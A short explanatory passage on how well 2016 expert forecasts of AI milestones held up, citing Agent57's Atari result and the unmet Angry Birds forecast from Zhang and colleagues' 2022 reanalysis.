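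Some other 2016 forecasts have proved too late, and others too early. Zhang and colleagues' reanalysis gave a date of late 2033 for software that could beat professional testers at all Atari games, but DeepMind's Agent57 beat the human benchmark in March 2020. The 2016 respondents expected a program to outplay the best people at the video game Angry Birds by about 2020, but none had when Zhang and colleagues published their paper in 2022. The paper doesn't break these results down by region, and with about 40 people answering each question, a regional score would be very uncertain.

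Accurate forecasts about jobs or games also wouldn't show that a group was right about human-level AI, since Zhang and colleagues found no clear link between people's forecasts for milestones and their forecasts for human-level AI.
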